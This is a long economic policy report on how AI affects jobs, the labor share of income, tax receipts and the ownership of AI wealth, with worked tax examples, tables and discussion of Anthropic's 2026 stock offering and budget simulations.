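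Suppose an industry has seven identical companies. A task costs $100 if a worker does it and $30 if AI does it, so automating it saves the company $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces workers' income by $70 and the industry's sales by $35. The company that automated the task bears only a seventh of the lost sales, or $5. The cost of adapting AI to a task rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to $100 for the hardest.

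Each company keeps automating as long as the next task costs less than $65 ($70 − $5) to adapt, so it automates 65% of its tasks. If the seven companies decided together, they would subtract the whole $35 instead of $5 and stop at 35%. Averaged over all tasks, automation would then add about $6.10 per task to profits instead of $1.60. But a company that held back alone would lose its own savings and still suffer from the others' layoffs. An agreement to automate less wouldn't last, because each company would gain by breaking it.

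A levy of $30 per automated task would solve the problem in this example. Each company would bear the part of the $35 that otherwise falls on its rivals, and all seven would stop automating at 35%. A proportional tax on profit wouldn't change how much a company automates, because the choice that earns the most before the tax also earns the most after it. A basic income wouldn't either, because it raises every company's sales by the same amount however much that company automates. Wage insurance or successful retraining would reduce the necessary levy. It would fall to $15 if displaced workers recovered 65% of their income, and if they moved to better-paid jobs, the government should subsidize automation instead.

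These results depend on several assumptions:

- The industry has more than one company. A monopolist would bear the whole loss of sales and take it into account.
- The profit tax allows companies to deduct all their costs as they arise. A tax with slower write-offs would discourage automation.
- Owners spend none of their profit on the industry's products. Relaxing this makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. If owners spent half of their profit there, which is the share of income that workers spend, each company would still automate about 61% of its tasks, well above the 35% that would be best for all seven.
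- Companies can't avoid the levy by moving the work abroad.

The model also measures money rather than goods. The industry produces as much as before, and its prices fall when its sales fall, so customers with secure incomes can buy more. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas leave this gain out of their comparison, and it could offset some of the loss. They present the trap as a danger, not something already happening. The clearest sign of it would be falling profits in an industry during mass layoffs, since cheaper technology normally raises profits.

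### Who bears a tax on capital?

A company can pass the cost of a corporate tax on to others. If a state raises its tax on profits, investors who can earn 5% after tax elsewhere will invest less in that state until the remaining projects pay 5% after tax again. Its workers then have less equipment, produce less and earn less. If investors could move all their money freely, workers would bear the entire tax.

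The evidence suggests that workers bear part of the corporate tax. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Suárez Serrato and Zidar, which estimated the workers' share at 35% by comparing local areas in the United States. In another study they cite, employment rose by 2% and investment by 3.3% in counties where companies benefited more from faster write-offs, but wages didn't change. Both studies compare places within one country. Moving a business abroad is usually harder than moving it within a country, so workers might bear less of a national tax.

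Neither study is about AI, and AI could change the answer. Lower investment hurts workers if the missing equipment would have made them more productive, but it may help them if that equipment would have replaced them. If machines could do all the work, more capital would no longer raise wages. A capital tax could still slow growth, which would leave less to share.

A tax that falls only on economic rent does not discourage investment, so it does not reduce workers' equipment or pay. But a company may be able to avoid the tax by reporting its profit in a lower-tax country, without moving any equipment. The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* therefore proposes an international tax with higher rates for the most profitable companies. Consumption taxes are harder to avoid this way because governments collect them where customers live.

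In their survey of redistributive policies, Growiec and colleagues prefer capital taxes that pay for a basic income, or a program that gives everyone a share of the capital itself. They expect nearly all income to eventually go to owners of physical capital, in which case other taxes would miss most of it. But they deliberately leave saving decisions out of their framework, so it can show which taxes would reach that income but not how much investment those taxes would discourage, which is Korinek and Lockwood's main concern.

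Nobody yet knows whether AI will mostly help workers or replace them. Choi and Connell (2026) conclude in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation* that any fixed tax policy would be too fragile, noting that even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree on this question. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, advises legislators not to change the tax base on the assumption that labor income will decline. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments could insure themselves by buying shares in AI companies. The shares would earn modest returns if AI fell short of expectations, and would probably pay the most if AI moved income from wages to profits, which is when wage taxes would raise less.

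## Current statistics: jobs, the labor share and tax receipts

In the United States, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is still growing, but the number of workers in their early twenties in those occupations has fallen. Labor's share of income has fallen to a record low, and federal tax receipts have grown a little more slowly than the economy. Economists find that most of the fall in the labor share happened before generative AI, and that a change in tax law explains much of the slow growth in receipts.

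### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with over 26 million American employees. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026, at firms that stayed in the data throughout. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up, based on existing ratings.

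Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6%. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%, so there is no sign of mass job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the two most exposed fifths is therefore 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with the other three. This shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

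The shortfall is small next to the whole workforce. Workers aged 22 to 25 hold less than 10% of the jobs in the sample, and about 57% of those jobs were in the two exposed fifths. A 21-point gap on 57% of 10% is at most about 1.2% of all jobs. Even if each of those jobs had paid the average wage and none of those workers had found other work, the loss would have lowered labor's share of income by about 0.6 percentage points. This estimate is too high, because young workers earn less than average and some of them took less exposed jobs instead.

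The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Layoffs and resignations fell in both exposed and unexposed occupations, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college graduates. Base pay hasn't diverged the way employment has. Unemployment insurance is poorly suited to this pattern because it pays people who have lost a job, and a graduate who never got one usually has no claim.

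Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared occupations by how people use AI in them, using data that the AI company Anthropic publishes about its model Claude. The data distinguish between handing tasks over to Claude and working through them with it. For each standard deviation increase in hand-over use, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. Collaborative use had no such association, and among workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with slightly faster growth. This is their best evidence that AI is involved, since it's hard to see why another cause, such as higher interest rates, would affect occupations differently depending on how people use Claude in them.

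### Interest rates, over-hiring, tariffs and degrees

Several other things affected the job market after 2022. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind growth in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for some of them. The margins are standard errors, so a gap less than about twice its margin could easily be due to chance.

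| What the comparison allows for | Gap at firms in the data since 2018 (points) | Gap at firms in the data since 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 ± 3.6 | 19.3 ± 3.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 ± 4.1 | 17.4 ± 3.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 ± 4.6 | 18.5 ± 4.7 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 ± 5.3 | 5.9 ± 7.5 |
| All three | 8.0 ± 5.7 | 5.1 ± 7.5 |

Interest rates explain little, and the gap went on widening long after rates had peaked.

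Over-hiring is a more plausible explanation, since exposed occupations rose relative to others during the pandemic and some of the later decline may have been firms shedding the excess. But by November 2022 these occupations had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, and they then fell below it. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

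Tariffs don't explain the timing of the shortfall well. President Trump imposed the recent ones in 2025, and the shortfall had reached 15% by July of that year. A tariff also affects a whole company, so comparing workers within the same firm should remove most of its effect. That comparison gave a gap of 13% in the July 2025 data, though the within-firm estimates have proved more sensitive to how the researchers prepare the data.

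Education is hard to separate from the effect of AI because exposed occupations employ many graduates. Controlling for education cuts the gap by half or more, to a size that could be due to chance. Young graduates may be facing a few years of weak hiring for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be the reason, because it is good at the kind of written knowledge that colleges teach. In that case, controlling for education removes part of the effect that researchers want to measure. A similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree is some evidence that AI is responsible. The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations.

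In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, published by the tax research group the Tax Foundation, Muresianu argues that the case for AI as the main cause of the entry-level slowdown is weak. That seems too dismissive given the pattern of Claude use, but nobody can currently rule it out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues decline to call their estimates causal. Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that don't seems a better test, and several researchers have tried it. But adopters differ from other firms in many ways, and a firm that expects to automate may stop hiring before it adopts AI.

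### Four figures for the labor share

Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department figures in Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). Gross domestic income is all the income earned from production in the country, and in principle it equals GDP. At this rate, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of it.

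Other measures of the labor share are several points higher, and some critics quote one of about 70%. Most of the difference is in what counts as income. Suppose that of every $100 of gross domestic income, employees receive $49.60 and self-employed people $7, while $6 goes to taxes on production such as sales taxes and tariffs, and $17 covers depreciation, the wear on buildings, equipment and software. The remaining $20.40 is profit, interest and rent. (Only the $49.60 is an official figure here. The rest are round numbers close to recent American ones.)

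| Measure | Calculation | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay out of all income | 49.6 ÷ 100 | 49.6% |
| Without production taxes, and with self-employed income split between labor and capital like the rest | 49.6 ÷ 87 | 57.0% |
| Also without depreciation | 49.6 ÷ 70 | 70.9% |

The labor share can be reported as about 57% or as 49.6% for the same economy in the same quarter, because the lower figure doesn't count any self-employment earnings as pay.

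The labor-share series that economists quote most often comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and covers nonfarm businesses. It counts self-employed people's work at an employee's hourly pay, which raises the share. Excluding government lowers the share because most of the income from government production is employees' pay. Labor's share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 53.6% a quarter earlier and has averaged about 55.6% this decade, according to the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *حصة العاملين الأمريكيين من الدخل تهبط إلى أدنى مستوى منذ 1947* (2026).

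The labor share began falling long before ChatGPT. In a speech reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), Federal Reserve official Barr puts the postwar share at 60% to 65% until 2001, when it started to fall. The drop from 60% to 52.8% is 7.2 points, and this decade's average is already 4.4 points below 60%. Because that average mixes years before and after ChatGPT's release, the exact timing is unclear, but probably more than half of the fall came before the release. According to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026), economists disagree about how much of the fall to blame on automation, on workers' weaker bargaining power or on changes in how owners record business income. Owners can shift the recorded split without any change in who does the work, for instance by taking less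 salary and more profit from their own company.

A fall in the labor share after 2022 could also have causes other than employers replacing workers with AI. A chipmaker whose profits are very large relative to its payroll lowers the national labor share as it grows, even if none of its customers lay anyone off. Tariffs also lower the 49.6% figure slightly, because they count as part of gross domestic income but not as pay.

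### Is the decline an artifact?

Michel argues that labor's share of income has not declined and that, measured properly, it has fluctuated around 70% for almost a century. Muresianu gives the same figure since 1940 for labor's share of income after depreciation and production taxes.

Subtracting depreciation makes sense. If a company earns $100 from a server and has to spend $30 of it replacing the server, the owner is only $70 better off. Businesses now use more software and computers, which wear out or become obsolete quickly, so depreciation is a growing part of gross income. The gross labor share can then fall even if owners gain nothing relative to workers. The net share is the better measure of who is getting richer, and Michel has a good point about much of the decline since 2001.

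It works less well for 2026. Depreciation changes slowly, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics series fell 0.8 points in one quarter. Corporate profits also reached a record share of income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), and the national accounts normally count profits after depreciation. However, a single quarter can mislead because statisticians revise these figures, and "around 70%" is too imprecise to rule out a fall of two or three points.

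A decline in the gross labor share that comes only from higher depreciation still reduces tax revenue, because governments tax wages and profits but let companies deduct depreciation. At the earlier illustrative rates of 30% on labor and 15% on capital, with labor getting 70% of net income, the average tax on net income is 25.5%. If depreciation rises by one percentage point of GDP, revenue therefore falls by about 0.26% of GDP, more than the 0.15% lost when a point moves from wages to profits. An economy that relies on short-lived AI chips could have a stable net labor share and still collect less tax relative to its GDP.

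### Federal receipts

The federal government collected a record $5.40 trillion in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, 3% more than the year before (Burns, 2026, *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*). The Treasury put the $1.99 trillion deficit at 6.2% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32.1 trillion and receipts of about 16.8% of GDP. The same calculation for fiscal 2025 gives 17.1% (CBO's figure was 17.3%), so receipts fell by a few tenths of a percentage point as a share of GDP.

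Individual income and payroll taxes together rose by $132 billion, or 5%, from October to April, according to CBO. That is about as fast as the economy grew, so these taxes did not cause the slip. If they still make up 84% of revenue, as Price and Suresh found for 2024, they come to about 14% of GDP. Over the first nine months of the fiscal year, the tax that employers withhold from pay grew by 4%, while the payments that people make themselves, largely on investment and business income, grew by 9%, according to Thomson Reuters' *CBO estimates FY 2026 budget deficit hits $1.4 trillion* (2026). The 9% figure is the nearest thing to a current measure of capital gains tax, because the Treasury's monthly totals don't separate that tax from other income tax, and the IRS can do so only after people have filed their returns.

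Corporate tax receipts, by contrast, fell by 24% in the same nine months, to $280 billion, while profits were heading for a record share of income. The receipts went from about 1.6% of GDP to about 1.2%, a larger drop than the decline in total receipts. CBO attributes the fall to the bigger deductions for investment in the 2025 tax law, so some of this tax is only deferred. Gordon and Patel warn in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that any significant revenue from windfall AI profits may be years away.

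Trade policy also affected total revenue. In February, CBO projected revenue of 17.5% of GDP for the year, according to the House Budget Committee (2026). The Supreme Court then struck down many of the 2025 tariffs, and the government refunded $145 billion, or about 0.45% of GDP. The refunds equal well over half the gap between projected and actual revenue.

Swings of this size make it impossible to isolate the effect of a falling labor share. In nonfarm business, which produces roughly three quarters of GDP, the labor share fell from this decade's average of 55.6% to 52.8%. At the illustrative tax rates, that drop would cost about 0.3% of GDP in tax revenue. The 2026 figures could include a loss that large, or rising stock prices could have more than offset it.

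### California's stock-market revenue

California has collected more tax from the AI boom than wage statistics would lead one to expect, because its income tax depends heavily on a small number of rich residents. The Nasdaq-100 index of mostly technology stocks has risen by more than 150% since late 2022, according to the California Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026). Income tax collections grew at twice their historical rate over the last three fiscal years, driven by investment gains and employees' stock pay. Stock pay is hard to classify as income from either labor or capital. When an engineer receives shares worth $500,000, the state taxes them as wages, but their value depends on what investors think of the company.

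Tax collections from April to October 2026 were $7.7 billion above forecast (Sisney, 2026, *Taxes $7.7 billion ahead of forecast since April*). If that pace continued until mid-2028, the state would have about $30 billion more than its June budget assumed. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature, forecasts only about $11 billion more. It thinks stocks are probably in a bubble, so it deliberately set its forecast below the recent trend as a precaution.

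Even with the boom, the office projects a $2 billion deficit for 2027–28 and larger ones afterward, because the state has committed to more spending than its revenue supports. If the market peaked at the end of 2026 and crashed during 2027, deficits would exceed $30 billion a year, far more than the state's reserves could cover. Yu (2026), in *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms*, reports a deficit of $35 billion by 2028–29 in that scenario. Stock prices can also move sharply without a crash. Between November 13 and 20, the S&P 500 fell 8.6%, and by November 24 it had regained about half of that.

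If AI disappointed investors and stocks crashed, California would lose capital gains revenue while most workers kept their jobs. If AI replaced workers and stocks stayed high, taxes on shareholders' gains might keep the state's revenue high for a while. If stocks crashed after companies had already cut their payrolls, the state would collect less income tax on both wages and capital gains.

### South Korea's chip profits

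South Korea has had a much larger windfall, from profits rather than share prices. Its two big chipmakers, Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, supply memory chips for data centers. The finance ministry expects their combined operating profit to rise from 91 trillion won in 2025 to 638 trillion in 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026). The ministry expects total tax revenue to rise by 28%, to 478.6 trillion won ($353 billion), with corporate tax up 61%. It also expects individual income tax to rise by about 17%, partly because chip and finance workers received large bonuses.

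The increase in corporate tax receipts came mostly after July and surprised forecasters. By July, receipts were only 4.4 trillion won higher than a year earlier (Jun, 2026, *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*). By the end of September, they were 51.9 trillion higher (Xinhua, 2026, *S. Korea's national tax revenue rises through September*). The government's original budget assumed total revenue of 390.2 trillion won for the year. The government raised this to 415.4 trillion in April and 478.6 trillion in September. If the September figure is right, the original estimate was about 18% too low, and a later one could be too high by as much.

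The ministry expects to collect 216.7 trillion won in corporate tax in 2027 and 180 trillion in individual income tax (Park, 2026, *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*). A tax on profits is outgrowing the tax on people, which is nearly the reverse of the usual worry. This also makes the national budget dependent on two companies in an industry prone to booms and slumps. The government collected 373.9 trillion won in 2025, less than the previous record of 395.9 trillion in 2022. Some Koreans want new fiscal rules and a "Future Fund" that would save part of the windfall.

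South Korea is taxing what the rest of the world pays for AI hardware, so its revenue would rise in the same way even if the chips replaced jobs only in other countries.

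## Current statistics: who owns the assets that gain

The public shared in South Korea's windfall because the government taxes corporate profit. Rising share prices mainly benefit people who own shares, and in the United States the richest 10% of households own nearly 90% of the shares held outside pension plans. Much of the new wealth from AI so far has come from higher share prices rather than profits, so governments have yet to tax much of it.

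### Shares and pensions

The top 1% of US households hold 32.5% of household wealth, the most since the Federal Reserve's quarterly estimates began in 1989, and the bottom half hold 2.3%, according to *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026). Wealth is somewhat less concentrated in the euro area. In the European Central Bank's comparable accounts, the bottom half hold about 5% and the top tenth hold about 57%, while the top tenth in the United States hold roughly two thirds.

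Shares are much more concentrated than wealth overall. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5 American* (Liverance, 2026) reports that the top tenth own 88% of shares held outside retirement accounts. The table combines that percentage with dollar amounts from the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* and its companion series for the top 1%, the 90th to 99th percentiles and the bottom 50%. The amounts for the lower two groups are approximate.

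| Households, by wealth | Shares and mutual funds, third quarter of 2025 | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | $13.3 trillion | 24% |
| Next 0.9% | $15.0 trillion | 27% |
| Next 9% | $20.9 trillion | 37% |
| Next 40% | $6.1 trillion | 11% |
| Bottom 50% | $0.6 trillion | 1% |

That is about $100 million per household in the top 0.1% and $9,000 per household in the bottom half. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* include privately held corporations in "corporate equities" as well as publicly traded ones, so a family that owns a trucking company counts as a large shareholder in these figures.

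The richest have pulled away recently mainly because share prices rose. Between the first and third quarters of 2025, the top 1%'s shares and funds gained $5.0 trillion, while their total net worth grew by $4.7 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve's *Net Worth Held by the Top 1%*. The top 0.1% have more than doubled their wealth since 2019, while the wealth of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68%, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*. AI is only one of the reasons share prices rose.

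Pensions spread stock gains more widely than shares held outside them. In defined-contribution plans, such as 401(k)s, workers own an account and bear its gains and losses. The top 1% hold about 12% of the money in these plans, according to Federal Reserve figures for the top 0.1% and the next 0.9%. If rising share prices added $1 trillion to these accounts, and every account held the same mix of investments, the top 1% would get about $118 billion. They would get about $510 billion of a $1 trillion gain on shares held outside pension plans.

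Defined-benefit plans promise a pension based on salary and years of service. The top 1% hold only about 7% of these pension entitlements (the sum of the series for the top 0.1% and the next 0.9%). But a retired teacher's pension doesn't rise when the fund's AI shares do. The gain mostly reduces the employer's required contributions, which ultimately helps taxpayers when the pension is public.

Beren (2026) reports in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly* that only 19% of families owned individual company shares in 2025. The typical holding was $30,000, up 83% from the previous survey. For many other families, the most valuable claim on future income is Social Security, which the wealth accounts leave out. Payroll taxes fund Social Security, so these families depend much more on other people's wages than on share prices.

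### Who owns Anthropic

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It sold shares at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17. At that price, the Associated Press put the company's fully diluted value at roughly $1.75 trillion, which includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to holders of stock options. The approximately 13.3 billion shares already outstanding were worth about $1.3 trillion.

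The table shows the value of the main stakes at the offering price. The prospectus figures come from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and the founders' holdings come from *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The table also uses the closing announcement (Anthropic, 2026).

| Owner | Shares | Part of outstanding shares | Value at $83 |
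|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.94 billion | 14.6% | $161 billion |
| Google | 1.77 billion | 13.4% | $147 billion |
| Seven founders together | about 1.67 billion | about 12.6% | about $139 billion |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.13 billion | about 8.5% | $94 billion |
| Six other technology companies, through a private sale at the same time | about 0.19 billion | about 1.5% | $16 billion |
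| Employees, venture funds and everyone else | about 6.6 billion | about half | about $550 billion |

Amazon also holds notes that can convert into about 1.5 billion more shares, but only while its stake is no more than 12%.

Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in shares, or $44 million each on average, and at least 400 early hires have $100 million or more (Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*). The estimate may include stock that employees have yet to earn, so we can't simply subtract it from the table's last row. The estimated total is more than a third of the value of the shares that the poorer half of American households own outside their pension plans.

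More than 400 venture investors own parts of Anthropic, and none owns more than 5%. One of them, Iconiq, has invested more than $6 billion since 2025 and has a stake worth over $26 billion. Venture funds invest partly for pension plans and university endowments, so some of this gain goes to them. Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion, and their gain at the offering price was roughly $260 billion. Anyone with an index fund owns a little of that gain, but most of it belongs to the households that own most other shares.

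People who bought in the offering paid the full market price, so all of Anthropic's gain in value up to then went to earlier owners. Returns since then have depended on when people bought. The stock opened at $111.50 and closed its third day of trading, November 23, at $87.64, so someone who bought at the open was down 21%. By December 4 the price was about $120, about 45% above the offering price, according to Fortune.

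Voting power at Anthropic isn't proportional to ownership. The founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Amazon and Google have no votes, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), its registration with the securities regulator. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects a majority of the board.

### Pledges to give the wealth away

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", and the company and its staff have promised to give away a lot of stock. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sorts the promises into three groups.

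- The company put 846.8 million shares, worth $70 billion at the offering price, into a Public Benefit Fund. The board may add 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion of stock. Anthropic gives three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff, which would add roughly $53 billion.
- The seven founders have each pledged 80% of their stock, together worth $112 billion at the offering price.

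The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will get the money or when. The Public Benefit Fund already holds its shares, but it is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which has announced no timetable for giving anything out. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to charities and direct payments to particular groups as possibilities, and gives AI's effect on workers as an example of what the fund might address.

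If everyone kept every promise to donate, the gifts would total about $250 billion at the offering price, or about a sixth of the company's fully diluted value. That equals 40% of what all Americans gave to charity in 2025. Private owners would still hold the other five sixths of the company, and the donors rather than voters would choose who receives the gifts.

OpenAI has a firmer arrangement. When it restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation must use its stake for charitable purposes, and it appoints the company's directors. But it gave up its earlier claim to all profits above a cap on investors' returns. If OpenAI becomes enormously profitable, the stake could be worth much less than that claim would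 have been.

### Where profits have appeared

The largest profits from AI so far have gone to chip makers, including the two in South Korea. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that train AI models, earned more than $100 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026.

Data-center owners also stand to gain. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue comes from sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. Payments like these are revenue rather than profit, and they depend on AI companies' continued ability to pay. Part of the money comes from investors. Anthropic raised about $118 billion from its offering and the private sale, and Google was among the buyers.

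Anthropic itself roughly breaks even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, then an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers the company profitable because it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Its accounts show an $80 billion loss, which came from revaluing notes as its stock went up. But Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

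The wealth of Anthropic's shareholders therefore depends on future profits. To give them a 5% return on $1.5 trillion, the company would eventually have to earn $75 billion a year after tax, more than its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Electricity suppliers have gained too. PJM, which runs the power grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. The price it pays rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion bill for 2025–26 to data centers. Much of the money went to existing plants, so it was largely economic rent. Households and businesses paid it through their electricity bills.

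Firms that use AI show the least profit from it. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI*, and over 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity in the previous three years. The executives expected larger effects in the next three. Models have improved much since the survey. Firms that cut their costs may also have had to cut their prices.

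### What users gain

Profits and share prices don't measure how much AI is worth to its users. If vendors compete hard, or customers can switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, most of the benefit goes to users. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024.

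Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025) tried to measure the benefit by asking Americans how much someone would have to pay them to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Over 12 months and about 82 million adult users, that comes to roughly $97 billion for 2024, about 0.3% of GDP. People tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the figure may be too high. But it leaves out savings by businesses, and far more people now use much better models.

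For a household in the bottom half, the benefit of using AI could easily matter more than owning shares. A benefit worth $98 a month comes to $1,176 a year, while a 5% return on $9,000 of shares is $450. But people can't pay rent with the benefit they get from AI, the government can't tax it, and it's very little to someone who has lost a $150,000 salary.

Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the value of new technology between 1948 and 2001, so most of the benefit went to users. If AI follows that pattern, either Anthropic's current valuation is much too high or the benefit to everyone else will be many times larger. The pattern could fail if training a leading model becomes so expensive that only two or three companies can afford it.

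Owners also take the losses when asset prices fall. Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with 27% at the peak of the internet boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). A stock market crash would make the distribution of wealth more equal, but it wouldn't make anyone in the bottom half better off, and some of them could lose their jobs.

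### Countries that use AI but own little of it

Suppose a company in a country with no AI industry replaces a worker who costs $50,000 a year and whose pay brings the government $17,500 in tax. The company buys the same work from an American vendor for $20,000. Its profit rises by $30,000, and the government collects $7,500 of that at a 25% corporate tax rate. If the vendor has little competition and charges $45,000, the government collects $1,250. Any tax on the vendor's profit goes to another country.

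When companies automate office work done in their own country, they or their customers keep the savings, but a country that exports office work may get none of them. When an American bank replaces a call center in the Philippines with AI, the Philippines loses the wages, the call center's profit and the foreign currency, while the savings go to the bank or its customers.

A country can gain from AI companies based elsewhere by owning shares in them. Norway's public investment fund holds on average about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies, so the Norwegian state gains when American AI firms rise in value. Poorer countries have little invested abroad and would have to rely on taxes. Countries that supply something scarce, as South Korea and Taiwan do with chips, can tax the profits their companies make from it.

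### When the tax on a fortune comes due

An unrealized gain is a rise in the value of something the owner hasn't sold. Each Anthropic founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering for roughly $280 million. If nearly all of that was gain, the federal tax at the top rate of 23.8% is about $67 million. Each founder also kept shares worth about $20 billion and owes no tax yet on the unrealized gain, so the tax comes to about 0.3% of that founder's fortune. A founder who wants to spend more can borrow against the shares without owing income tax, because a loan isn't income.

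Companies get the same deferral. Amazon reported $62.9 billion in gains on private investments in the first nine months of 2026, mostly from Anthropic, but generally owes corporate tax on such gains only when it sells. (The national accounts leave these gains out, so they don't explain the record profit share.)

Employees pay tax sooner than founders, at rates of up to 37%, because much of their stock is taxed as wages. The same gain can therefore raise more revenue if it begins as an employee's stock pay than if it goes to a founder.

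If an owner dies without selling, the heirs escape tax on the earlier gain because US law treats them as having bought the shares at their price on the day of death. The estate tax takes 40% of whatever exceeds an exemption of $15 million per person. For an owner whose $1 billion of shares cost $1 million, selling just before death would mean $238 million in capital gains tax and $299 million in estate tax. Holding the shares until death means only the estate tax, which is $394 million because the estate is larger. Owners can reduce the estate tax further with trusts, and anything left to a spouse or a charity is exempt. Canada instead treats death as a sale, so the tax on the gain comes due then.

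Giving shares to charity also avoids capital gains tax. If Anthropic's founders donate $112 billion of stock, the Treasury would lose up to $27 billion that it would have collected had they sold the shares, and the founders can claim deductions against their other income. If they would otherwise have held the shares until death, the Treasury would lose estate tax instead. The pledges could therefore considerably reduce private fortunes without adding to the revenue that pays for pensions and unemployment benefits.

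## Budget simulations: would tax revenue fall?

Five groups of researchers have tried to estimate AI's total effect on public budgets, and their headline findings conflict. RAND considers US federal revenue highly vulnerable, while the Yale Budget Lab and Dynan and colleagues expect AI to improve the federal budget. A team at Uppsala University expects AI to widen deficits in Europe if public services keep up with demand. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, sees little danger to the tax base. The findings conflict partly because the studies measure different things: revenue in dollars, the gap between revenue and spending, or debt relative to GDP.

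### RAND: new jobs and the price of AI

Price and Suresh built their simulation around two unknowns: whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether vendors charge monopoly prices for AI or sell it at cost. They consider a hypothetical economy where AI replaces all human labor and a transitional one where it replaces 10% of the workforce. The 10% case is within the range of current forecasts. *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?* (Wenger 2026), a summary of the same project, gives an estimate that AI could take over 10% to 15% of the hours Americans work over the next 15 years. Lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals would be hit hardest.

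If AI replaced all labor, every tax on labor would be at risk. Wenger puts these taxes at about two thirds of federal revenue. Price and Suresh put them at 84%, but they include the whole individual income tax, which brings in about half of federal revenue. Lowering their figure to two thirds requires attributing about a third of the income tax to income other than pay, whereas Korinek and Lockwood attribute a fifth. Wenger's figure is a better guide to what AI could displace, because investors still pay capital gains tax when workers lose their jobs.

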